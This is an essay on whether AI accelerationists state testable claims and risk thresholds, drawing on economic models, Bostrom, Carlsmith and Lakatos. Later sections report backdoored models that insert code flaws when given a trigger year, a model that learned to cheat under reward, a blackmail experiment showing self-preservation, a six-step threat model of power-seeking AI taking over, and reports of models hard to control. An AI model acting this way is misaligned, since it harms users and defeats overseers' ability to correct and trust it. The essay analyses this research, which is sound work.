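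Extinction claims are also hard to test against history, because no civilisation can look back on its own extinction. Suppose 1,000 planets each invent ten dangerous technologies. If each technology has a 10% chance of killing its inventors, about 350 civilisations survive all ten. If the chance is 0.1%, about 990 do. Historians on every surviving planet count ten alarms and no extinctions, and conclude that alarms are always false. Their record is the same whether the risk from each technology was 10% or 0.1%.

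Philosophers disagree about whether the survivors can learn anything from having survived. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen and finds that all of them have missed. He argued that the prisoner should suspect they missed on purpose, even though the prisoner could not have observed any other outcome. By this reasoning, survival is some evidence of safety, and the likelihood ratio in the planetary example is 990 to 350, or about 2.8. Opponents argue that survivors were bound to find themselves alive, so the ratio is 1.

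Lesser disasters and near misses don't have this problem, because people survive to record them. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine harassed by American warships reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. A list of technological fears that never came true would include nuclear war as a false alarm, despite near misses like this one.

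## Is the position about values and risk tolerance instead of predictions?

An accelerationist could agree that every near miss on such a list was real and still want to build AI as fast as possible. Test pilots and heart patients knowingly take risks that other people would refuse, and we don't usually think they are mistaken about the facts. If accelerationists differ from their critics in the same way, evidence about AI may be irrelevant to their position, because observations can't refute a willingness to take risks.

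Andreessen's manifesto can be read as a statement of values, since it praises leaps into the unknown, and Fortune described it as partly a tirade against risk management. Andreessen also supports this attitude with factual claims. He argues that the precautionary principle of holding back a technology until somebody shows that it is safe stopped the West from building nuclear power on a large scale, and that this did enormous harm. Historians and engineers can check that claim. He had argued in the a16z essay that AI won't kill everyone. Somebody who thinks a danger is imaginary hasn't told us how much real danger he would accept, so people who put a number on the risk and still want to go ahead are better examples of a position based on risk tolerance.

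### Accelerationists who accept the risk

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues in *Winning the power to lose* (2025) that the dispute over accelerating AI is mainly about facts. She thinks most people on both sides want a good future and don't want to die, and that whoever is wrong will lose along with everyone else. She compares accelerationists to a dog that escapes from its owner onto a road. The dog has got its way, but if it likes being alive, whether it is better off depends on who was right about the traffic.

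Adam Kaufman replied below the essay that people can agree completely about the facts and still act differently. Some would happily accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of a superintelligence that does what humans want. Others would refuse a 10% chance of extinction even for a 90% chance of utopia.

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up and places himself on the accelerationist side, defended this view in the same discussion. He puts the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%. He cares mainly about people who are alive now, including everyone's ageing parents, and expects advanced AI to speed up the development of medicine that could save them. Distant generations matter less to him because our choices determine whether they will exist. To the extent that he cares about the distant future, he doesn't much mind whether humans or AIs inhabit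 it.

No experiment could show that Barnett is wrong to care about those things. But he also relies on the 4% estimate and on a belief that a one-year pause would barely reduce it. He holds that belief because he thinks safety research progresses mostly when people are building and using new systems. Later in the discussion, he wrote that his core disagreement with one critic probably came from "differing factual assumptions".

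### The risk threshold

We can separate the two kinds of disagreement with a short calculation. Let G be how good things will be if AI goes well, B how good they will be after a catastrophe, and W how good they will be if people wait. If the probability of catastrophe is p, going ahead is worth (1 − p)G + pB on average. This is more than W as long as p is below

p* = (G − W) ÷ (G − B)

This is the risk threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which a person with those values would prefer to slow down.

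The units don't matter, so let W = 1 for life as it is and B = 0 for everyone's death. Someone who thinks a successful AI future would be 10% better than ordinary life has G = 1.1 and a threshold of 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%, and would refuse Kaufman's 10% gamble. Someone who thinks it would be twice as good has a threshold of 50% and would be indifferent to the coin toss.

Some apparent risk tolerance comes from a forecast of what will happen if one's own country waits. Another reader of Grace's essay pointed out that many people want to race because they fear what a rival country would do with superintelligence. If they expect a hostile government to get there first, waiting might be worth only 0.5 to them. With G = 2, this gloomier forecast raises their threshold from 50% to 75% without any change in their attitude to risk.

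The formula also leaves out consent. David Patterson, in the same discussion, imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with something that has a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of letting her live to 200. If she would otherwise have lived to 80, this raises her expected remaining life from 74 years to about 127. Her mother would still be furious, and nearly everyone would side with the mother. A person's willingness to take risks is a good reason for them to climb mountains, but a much weaker reason for a policy that endangers eight billion other people.

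Even if we set that objection aside, an accelerationist with a threshold of 9% or 50% still has to claim that the actual risk is lower, and evidence can count against that claim. A 4% risk corresponds to odds of 1 to 24, and a 9% risk to odds of about 1 to 10. If a piece of evidence is 2.4 times as likely when catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, it is enough to raise the risk from 4% to 9% and reverse the policy. With a threshold of 50%, the evidence would have to be 24 times as likely.

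Barnett has written that he probably wouldn't cure ageing if doing so raised the probability of human extinction by about 40 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of his limit. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 would raise his estimate from 4% to 40%. That is a lot of evidence, but a series of serious incidents could supply it.

### How much growth is worth a risk of extinction?

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, derived thresholds from fairly standard economic assumptions. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that he began with back-of-the-envelope calculations out of curiosity and found the results surprising.

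In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. Society decides how many years to use it, after which the growth and the danger stop and consumption stays at its new level. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worth having as long as that multiple is below 10, because 1% of it is then less than the 10% gain in consumption.

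As people get richer, v rises. Another restaurant meal adds little to the life of someone who already eats out every night, but that person has more to lose by dying. How fast v rises depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption, and Jones compared several possibilities:

- In the case he presented at Markus' Academy (2023), an online lecture series, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. It then takes 40 years for v to climb from 6 to 10. By that time people consume 55 times as much, and they have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction.
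- If extra consumption loses its appeal faster, so that well-being approaches a ceiling, v reaches 10 after about four and a half years. Consumption has risen by 57%, and the accumulated risk is only about 4%.

These two societies agree on every fact about AI, yet one accepts about eight times as much risk as the other. This is the best support the values reply could have. But if the danger were 2% a year instead of 1%, another year of AI would be worth having only while v was below 5. Since v is already 6, neither society would use the AI at all. Doubling the risk, which is well within the range of expert disagreement, would matter more than the difference in their values.

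In a second model, Jones lets AI improve medicine as well. If it halves death rates, even people whose well-being is near its ceiling will accept an extinction risk of around 25% or more. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra restaurant meals do, so people will accept a risk of dying for a chance to live longer.

In Jones's simpler model, the annual danger is the same however long people wait, so nobody gains from a pause to do safety research. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* so that pauses and investment could make AI safer. In August 2025, Houlden corrected a coding error that had kept the program from finding the best answers, and reported that the corrected code favours a pause under some of the assumptions.

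### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom persuaded many people to worry about AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence should be compared to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. A healthy person has no reason to play Russian roulette, but a patient who will soon die without an operation may sensibly accept a high chance of dying during it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously.

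His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With W = 40, G = 1,400 and B = 0, the threshold formula gives 1,360 ÷ 1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 20 ÷ 60, or 33%. The two thresholds differ only because they use different forecasts of how much AI would improve medicine.

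Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk over time. Here are some of his results, first for people who value every year of life equally and then for people who value each later year 3% less than the one before:

| Chance of catastrophe if launched now | Yearly fall in that chance | Best delay if all years count equally | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
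| 5% | A tenth | None | None |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | None | None | Never launch |
| 80% | A hundredth | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |

In the top three rows, people with the same values should launch at once or wait around a decade, depending on how dangerous AI is. The fourth row supports the values reply, because when safety research achieves nothing, patient people should immediately accept a 50% chance of death for the sake of those centuries, while people who discount the future should never accept it.

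Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, but he sums up the practical upshot as moving quickly until superintelligence is ready to launch, then pausing, probably for months or a few years, to study the finished system. In one version of the model, researchers test the system during the pause, and the best plan is to launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. So even someone with a very high tolerance for risk could say in advance which results should delay a launch. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

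His critics mostly attacked the decision to count only the welfare of people already alive. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may even want to keep living in a world they understand. Another critic pointed out that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked humanity's survival for any slim chance of immortality, and we would probably not be here.

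Bostrom replied that love for one's grandchildren is a reason to wait and love for one's parents a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also said he wouldn't endorse this way of counting as the whole of ethics, and had left the survival of humanity for a separate analysis. That seems a fair defence of the paper as philosophy. But it means that an accelerationist who cites the 97% figure also has to defend the values behind it, and few people would accept everything those values imply. For example, Bostrom notes that one can read the risk as the fraction of people who will die. On that reading, a machine certain to kill 97% of us and give the rest 1,400 years each would be worth building, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40.

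How many people care about the survival of humanity as such is an empirical question. Stefan Schubert and colleagues found in 2019 that most people, when given no further information, did not regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills most of humanity. Most did when told that the survivors' descendants would have a long and very good future. People's values here seem to depend partly on what they expect, so learning a fact about the future might change them.

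### The price of a year

Jones and Bostrom leave open how much a year of delay would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Logan Riggs, another of Grace's readers, reasoned that because about 1% of the world's population dies each year, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than one percentage point. This assumes that superintelligence would save the people who die each year, and that only people now alive count.

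Other people in the discussion would accept a year's delay for a much smaller gain in safety. Barnett thought the common-sense figure was closer to 1 point than to 0.1. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that society would endorse about 0.01. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put his own figure at 0.002, leaving aside the danger that the world becomes less stable in the meantime. Greenblatt's figure is a five-hundredth of what Riggs asks for, and most of that gap probably comes from values.

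Even so, a fact could lead them to support the same policy. Greenblatt estimates that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a half, or perhaps a third. If it also halved the 4% risk of extinction that Barnett estimates, the risk would fall by two percentage points, or one point per year of delay, which is about the reduction Riggs asks for. Someone with values like Barnett's and his estimate of the danger would then have little reason to oppose the pause. Barnett opposes it because he thinks it would reduce the risk by only a tiny amount. It would be evidence against his view if AI companies that spent a few extra months on a new model regularly found and fixed dangerous faults that their rivals missed.

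### When catastrophe is no loss

This assumes that a catastrophe would be worse than waiting. If B equals W, the threshold formula becomes (G − W) ÷ (G − W), which is 100%. Waiting is then not the better choice at any lower probability of catastrophe, so evidence about the risk makes no difference to the policy.

Some people hold the successor view, that a future of AI minds without humans could be as good as, or better than, one with humans, though hardly anyone thinks that everyone's death would be no loss. Verdon and bayeslord, who lack loyalty to biology, lean toward the successor view. When people tried to arrange a public debate between Verdon and his critics in late 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he could take part in theory but wasn't sure what they would debate, since they didn't seem to disagree about which actions would cause which outcomes. He would call a future without humans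 terrible, and he thought Verdon would call it good.

If Yudkowsky read Verdon correctly, no discovery about AI could settle their argument. One of Verdon's defenders replied that Yudkowsky had misread him. According to this defender, Verdon doesn't expect AI to exterminate humans, because that would leave less consciousness in the world and because markets would have no reason to cause extinction. If so, his optimism rests on the market-selection argument, and evidence about how AI products behave under competition would count for or against it.

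The successor view doesn't seem to have been popular among e/acc supporters either. Surveys at the time suggested that only about 15% of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles were content with an outcome that killed all humans. Such surveys are rough, but if these were close to right, most supporters had an ordinary risk threshold, and their position depended on the risk being below it. The same is true of Barnett, who is fairly relaxed about AIs inheriting the distant future but says it would be a tragedy if the people alive today died.

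People who hold the successor view usually have expectations about what the successors will be like. In a comment on Grace's essay, hold_my_fish argued that AIs will face the same problems our biological descendants would have faced and will therefore come to behave similarly, in particular by cooperating because conflict is wasteful. This prediction relies on convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar traits, such as the body shape of sharks and dolphins. Richard Kennaway objected that evolution has also produced crabs and trees, which have very little in common. Barnett thinks a sophisticated AI's preferences matter even if they look bizarre to us, but Greenblatt told him that even on this view, some AI futures would be many times better than others. Anyone who accepts that has a reason to find out which kind we are likely to get.

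### Would "zombie" intelligences lose?

Verdon and bayeslord make one such prediction in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, where they claim that "zombies" will lose out to conscious intelligences. This matters because things could not go well for anyone in a galaxy populated only by machines that feel nothing.

Suppose someone thinks conscious AIs would be as good as humans (a value of 1) and zombies would be worth nothing. If the AIs that replace us are certain to be conscious, B is 1 and the risk threshold is 100%. If there is an even chance that they will be zombies, B falls to 0.5. With G = 1.1, the threshold drops to 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%. Learning that they were wrong about zombies could therefore make this person fairly cautious, even though evidence of risk couldn't move them before.

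The claim is hard to test, first because the meaning of "zombie" is unclear. In philosophy, largely because of David Chalmers, the word refers to a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but experiences nothing. Competition can favour one machine over another only if they behave differently, so it could never eliminate zombies of that kind. Verdon and bayeslord must mean machines that do worse at something because they lack consciousness.

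We would then need a way to recognise consciousness without looking at which systems win. Otherwise "conscious systems win" would be as empty as "the survivors survive". The notes come close to this kind of emptiness because they describe consciousness as something intelligence turns into once there is enough of it, as water turns to steam. If every highly intelligent system is automatically conscious, there can never be a highly intelligent but unconscious system to lose the contest.

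A fair test would need a theory of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, a system is conscious when many specialised parts share information through a common channel with limited capacity. Engineers could build pairs of AI systems with equal computing power, give only one system in each pair such a channel, and have the two compete at a wide range of tasks. If the systems without the channel kept winning, that would count against the claim, though a defender could respond that the theory is wrong. The rival integrated information theory implies that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run. If so, today's AI systems are already zombies, and they beat conscious humans at more tasks every year.

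Some evidence, however, suggests that conscious perception does something useful in humans. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, can often point to objects that they insist they can't see. But they usually do this less well than people with normal sight, and they seldom act on what they have detected unless somebody prompts them. The brain damage alone might explain this poor performance. Consciousness also evolved, which may mean that it helped our ancestors, or only that it came along with something else that did.

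Even if conscious AIs do win, they might not be kind or happy. Cats are presumably conscious, which is no comfort to mice.

In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote out a bolder claim that accelerationists could make to close this gap. They would have to predict that AIs built on "almost any set of design principles" will value other sentient minds for their own sake, look on the world with wonder, and forbid slavery wherever they rule. They would also have to say that they would back off if convinced that this was false. One reader replied that they believed roughly this, with some caveats.

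Put that way, the successor view can be falsified. The words "almost any" imply that researchers could train AI systems in many ways and for many purposes, and nearly always get systems that care about others. Anthropic's experiment with a model trained in an environment that rewarded cheating is one small piece of evidence against this. A defender might say that care for others appears only at much higher levels of intelligence. That reply would be legitimate if it came with an estimate of the level. Without one, no evidence could count against the prediction until it was too late for humans to act on it.

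### Does survival make values right?

Verdon has suggested a way to avoid a separate argument about values. In a Twitter thread, he wrote that one can derive what ought to be, by which he meant "what is probable", from the equations of thermodynamics. He admitted that he was deliberately confusing two meanings, but added that they converge. He argues that people get their values from their culture, that cultures compete, and that the values that last will be those that help their holders grow in number and power. He thinks this selection is itself a product of dissipative adaptation, so physics ultimately determines our values.

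The physical premise is doubtful, but even if it is true, it shows only that people in the future will probably value growth, not that they will be right to. David Hume criticized this kind of jump in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he complained that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how they got there. To reach a conclusion about what is good, Verdon needs a premise about what is good, such as "whatever values survive are right", and his equations don't contain one.

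Kunnas argues in *Hume Was Right* that Hume never said facts have no bearing on morality, though people sometimes read him that way. Verdon can fairly use facts in a moral argument, as everyone does, but the particular premise he needs is a problem. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in some of the most powerful societies on Earth, and that didn't make it right. The biologist Thomas Huxley, a leading public defender of Darwin's theory, warned in 1893 against looking to evolution for moral guidance, because thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. A reader of the e/acc notes made the point with the example of a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines on the grounds that it is the will of the universe for her nutrients to return to the soil.

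The prediction about which values will last is more interesting because it could turn out to be false. The Amish, who adopt new technology only after considering whether it would harm their communities, have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to around 400,000. South Korea, one of the countries most enthusiastic about technology, has so few children that each generation is less than half the size of the last. Verdon could reply that energy use is a better measure of growth than population, or that a century is too short to judge. But if it will take centuries to find out which values last, nobody knows the answer today, and an accelerationist can't use it as a reason to hurry.

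## Have accelerationists named anything that would change their minds?

In the a16z essay, Andreessen asks people who fear AI what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that we were getting into a danger zone. He complains that these questions go mostly unanswered. They are good questions that also apply to his own claims.

### Andreessen's questions, put to Andreessen

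Andreessen says that technology will never destroy jobs and that AI will not decide to kill humanity. Both are claims about the world, but he says less about what evidence would refute them. Mass unemployment would count against the claim about jobs, but he names no level of unemployment and no date. Only the end of humanity could refute the other claim outright, which would be too late for anyone to change their mind.

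That makes his question about the danger zone the most important one. He doesn't say what he would expect to see beforehand if he were wrong, and since he considers the idea a category error, he presumably thinks there is no danger zone to enter. He writes that AI will no more come alive than your toaster will. But most people could say what would change their minds about a toaster. They would worry if it found a way to stop them unplugging it, whether or not it was alive.

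Andreessen says that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and he calls developing it a moral obligation. He should tell readers what would count against these claims. An accelerationist could object that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict something, as it lies with the prosecution in a trial. That would be a good defence if Andreessen had said only that nobody has shown AI to be dangerous.

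### Verdon's argument from chaos

In 2023, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked Verdon for his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Verdon said he didn't have one. He thinks evolution has made people dwell on frightening futures, so their estimates come out too high. He also argued that nobody can know the likelihood of particular futures in a chaotic system like society. Anyone who could, he said, would be very rich from trading stocks.

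In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, at least until they are as big as the system allows:

error after time t = error at the start × e^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast the system magnifies errors. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is a thousand times its original size. That takes about ten doublings, or 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would add only another 20 days.

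Chaos is a good reason to avoid predicting exactly what will happen in 2060, but not to refuse to give probabilities. A roulette wheel magnifies tiny differences in the croupier's throw, so nobody can predict the next number, yet zero still comes up about once in 37 spins. Insurers likewise profit by estimating how many houses will burn down, without knowing which ones.

Verdon had a stronger example. He was present at Google during simulations for its quantum supremacy experiment, in which a 53-qubit chip produced one of about nine quadrillion possible strings of zeros and ones. He said that even the biggest supercomputer couldn't estimate the probabilities of certain outcomes in such a system. But physicists knew roughly how the probabilities would be distributed across the strings, even though they knew almost nothing about any one string, and Google used that distribution to check the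 chip. "AI kills everyone this century" covers an enormous number of detailed futures, so it is more like a claim about the distribution than a claim about one string.

A better objection is that casinos and insurers have past records to work from, while nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Verdon comes close to making this objection. He said concentrated power is one of the biggest existential risks and "has a much higher likelihood in my Bayesian inference" than dangers borrowed from science fiction, because history is full of tyrants. This reasoning is sensible, but it compares the probabilities of two futures, which he had just said nobody could estimate.

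The argument from chaos is also a problem for his own optimism. In the same answer he said that the laws of physics are "the only prior we have", and that they favour growth. He could reply that physics determines the broad trend even when the details are unpredictable, as with the climate. But if broad trends are predictable, his critics can estimate them too, and if they aren't, he has no grounds for confidence in growth. He would need to show that growth is predictable despite the chaos but human survival isn't. That doesn't follow from the physics of dissipation, and there is no record of galactic civilisations to use as evidence.

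### A chain of events

Verdon told Fridman that he asks people who predict doom to trace a path of events that ends in catastrophe and give a good probability for each step. He said the path very often includes a step that is physically impossible or highly unlikely.

This is the nearest he came to a condition, and somebody had already met it, at least in form. In a report he first circulated in 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

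- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive (40%).
- Some of the unsafe ones seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
- The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

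Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%, though he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. If Verdon put the probability of the fifth step at 1% instead of 40%, the total would drop to about 0.13%, and the two could argue about that one number.

Verdon's request for a probability at each step still isn't a usable condition for changing his mind, because he doesn't say how high the total would have to be for him to want to slow down. The request is also inconsistent with his view that chaos makes such probabilities unknowable.

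A subtler problem with asking for a single path is that each path can be very unlikely even when the total risk is high. Any specific prediction of the moves Magnus Carlsen will use to beat a club player would almost certainly be wrong, but the club player will still lose. If there were a thousand separate routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a critic who described any one of them would sound absurd, although the total risk would be about 10%. Verdon knows this, since moments earlier he had complained that people who estimate p(doom) fail to add up all the possible futures.

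### Leahy, Buterin and Hsu

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, later debated Verdon for more than two and a half hours in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, partly about whether anyone should publish open-source designs for F-16 fighters. According to a viewer's running notes, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos – Connor Leahy debate*, it took about an hour of fairly direct questions before Verdon gave a simple answer, that some technologies should possibly be banned. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, a critic credits Verdon with some excellent questions but sees several versions of him in the recording, some bolder than others, and wishes he would "fully own or disown each of his positions".

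The concession matters because anyone who would ban some technologies can say what makes a technology bad enough to ban. Verdon hinted at his test in a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He said he detests comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons only destroy and have no use. If uselessness is his test for a ban, though, AI will never meet it, because a system that killed a million people would still be useful if it also designed new medicines.

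Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, debated Verdon in a recording that the venture capital firm a16z rebroadcast as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Buterin favours d/acc, his term for accelerating technology more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. The a16z crypto show's notes, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, list a segment of about eight minutes on whether to slow AI down, but they give no condition under which Verdon would agree to do so. Buterin is more willing to give numbers. According to Coinlive, he thinks a four-year delay in reaching human-level AI would be worthwhile and a four-hundred-year delay unacceptable.

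In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin also identified a fact that much of the disagreement could depend on, namely whether AI capability grows exponentially or faster. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a lab that is twice as capable as its rival stays twice as capable, but if growth is faster than exponential, the gap widens by itself. Suppose one lab's capability starts out growing at 20% a year and that of a rival half as capable at 10%, and each growth rate rises in proportion to capability. The lead grows from 2:1 to 6:1 after four years, and to about 60:1 eleven months later.

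Verdon told Fridman that he expects "just one big exponential", and he plans to prevent a runaway leader by keeping open models not too far behind the best. If growth were faster than exponential, even a small lag would soon become too large to close. Evidence of such growth would therefore count against his position, although he hasn't presented it as a test.

The Hsu interview was the best opportunity to ask Verdon what else would change his mind. It was long and friendly, and he said he wanted to be challenged, but nobody asked. John Greer, a film-maker who took part, did ask whether Verdon's conversations ever led anyone to change their mind. Verdon replied with stories of former doomers who had written to thank him.

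Verdon volunteered two statements that come closer to naming such evidence. In one, he said that today's AI systems have "little to no interest in self-persistence", and that if this changes, they may start trying to preserve themselves. Anthropic's blackmail experiment had already given some evidence of such a change, at least in older models. But Verdon concluded that people who threaten to unplug machines would then be provoking a war with them, not that developers should slow down. On that reasoning, evidence that AI systems try to preserve themselves counts against his critics.

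Verdon did change his mind on one point. He told Hsu and Greer that he used to want pure decentralisation, and now thinks that some balance with central control is important. He also allowed that "maybe we can have some regulation for AI", though nothing anyone is currently proposing, and preferably not until people understand how the technology works. People who want a pause cite the same lack of understanding as a reason to delay AI development. Verdon attributes his change of mind to first principles, not to anything he observed.

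In the founding notes of e/acc, his answers to Fridman about p(doom), and the interview on Manifold, Verdon named no observation that would make him want to slow AI down. Andreessen named none in either of his essays.

### Optimists with more to lose

Some opponents of a pause are better described as AI optimists than as accelerationists. They include Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the non-profit lab EleutherAI, and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in Oregon. In their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, they put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1% and called it worth considering. By giving a number, they accepted that the danger is a matter of degree.

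Their arguments are also much easier to test against evidence. Belrose and Pope point out that developers can read and alter every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. They argue that training would therefore break up a secret plot, because training could put the parts of the network that maintain it to better use. This implies that ordinary training should rarely leave hidden bad behaviour in place.

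A few weeks later, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that bears on the claim. They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. An optimist can fairly reply that the researchers had put the behavior there on purpose, and that training put little pressure on it to disappear. But an optimist who says this must also predict that such behavior won't arise on its own.

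Evidence could also weaken the case against a pause that Belrose published in September 2023, because it rests on three claims that could turn out to be wrong. She argued that safety researchers learn mainly by working with the newest systems, that a pause would drive research to less careful countries, and that capabilities would leap when the pause ended because computing hardware would have kept improving.

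### When is a defence reasonable?

Few scientists announce in advance what would make them give up a theory, so it would be harsh to condemn accelerationists for not doing so. How they treat contrary evidence when it arrives may be a fairer test. In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge this. He thought that scientists work within research programmes. Each has a hard core, which its members won't abandon, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails.

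Lakatos regarded such adjustments as normal. He called a research programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if its members only explain things after the event.

He illustrated how his view differed from Popper's with an imaginary astronomer who, like Le Verrier, proposes an unseen planet to explain an unexpected orbit. When a bigger telescope finds nothing, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the planet. When a satellite finds no dust, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite. Each suggestion can be tested, so Popper would have little to object to at any single step. But the series as a whole looks bad because nothing the astronomer predicts is ever found.

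The hard core of accelerationism is roughly that faster technological growth is good for civilisation. Its defenders protect it in several ways.

Andreessen promises a historic boom if AI is "allowed to develop and proliferate throughout the economy". If the boom doesn't arrive, anyone can blame regulation by saying that the authorities didn't allow enough. This may sometimes be true, but Lakatos would want the explanation to come with a prediction. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that David Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI, and that strict European liability rules take effect on 9 December. Supporters of liability could say now what they expect to happen to accidents and investment in Europe.

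**Extending the time horizon.** Verdon told Hsu that "things tend towards progress and getting better on a sufficient timescale", with occasional fluctuations. The founding notes of e/acc used a similar phrase, "sufficiently long timescales", in 2022, and it has become no more exact in the four years since. A progressive programme gives a timescale that can be checked. In 1705 Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and an astronomer in Saxony spotted it on Christmas Day that year.

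Some accelerationists explain their critics' fears by psychology or motive. Hsu asked Verdon what he says to somebody at a party who fears that AI will kill everyone. "I ask them if they have an anxiety disorder," Verdon replied. He was joking, but he then argued seriously that such people can't live with uncertainty. He had similarly told Fridman that neurotic people imagine only bad futures. Andreessen compares the fear of AI to an apocalypse cult and writes that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", though he says earlier in the same essay that impugning motives isn't enough. Sacks says that the warnings of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, are a strategy of regulatory capture, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

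Some of this may be accurate, and a person's motives are a reason to check their claims more carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false. The American government paid Frances Kelsey to look for problems with drugs, and she was right about thalidomide. Andreessen has a financial interest too, because he invests in AI companies.

The charge of neuroticism at least implies that worried people should be worse forecasters, which can be tested. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament on catastrophic risks in 2022 and later scored the forecasts that had come due. It found no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy and how much they feared extinction, though accuracy over three years may be a poor guide to accuracy over the rest of the century.

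In the 1990s, the English philosopher Nick Land and his circle at Warwick University popularised the word "hyperstition" for an idea that makes itself real. Land's writing on capitalism influenced Verdon, who applies the word to pessimism: "if you believe it, you're increasing the likelihood of it happening." He told Hsu that people who study dangerous viruses may end up leaking one, and that Anthropic brought trouble on itself by training models for cybersecurity.

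Predictions can help bring about what they predict. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Something similar seems to happen with AI. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained small language models on extra documents about AI misbehaving, and the models misbehaved more. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Verdon can claim this result as support, but it is awkward for Andreessen, who thinks AI can't acquire bad motives at all.

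However, an accelerationist who appeals to hyperstition can explain any outcome, crediting prosperity to the optimists' belief in it and blaming disaster on the pessimists. Warnings can also prevent the harm they describe. Programmers spent years repairing old software because people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, and very little went wrong. To apply hyperstition to AI, Verdon would have to say which warnings cause harm and which prevent it. He would also have to explain how worry could ruin a future that he calls inevitable.

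Critics of accelerationism protect their beliefs in similar ways. Some blame weak regulation for whatever goes wrong, or attribute their opponents' optimism to the money they make from AI. Many say that talk of a race with China creates the race, which is a form of hyperstition. Critics also move their predicted dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, pushed back his forecast for human-level AI by about two years during 2025. But he published the new dates with his reasons, so readers can check them.

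Lakatos thought it could be rational to stay with a losing research programme, since such programmes sometimes recover, as long as its members admitted how badly it was doing. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, this standard never rules out staying. The lack of a limit is a serious weakness, especially if the next test of a theory could be a catastrophe.

### The Axios report

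Accelerationists received new evidence on 24 November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources say many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

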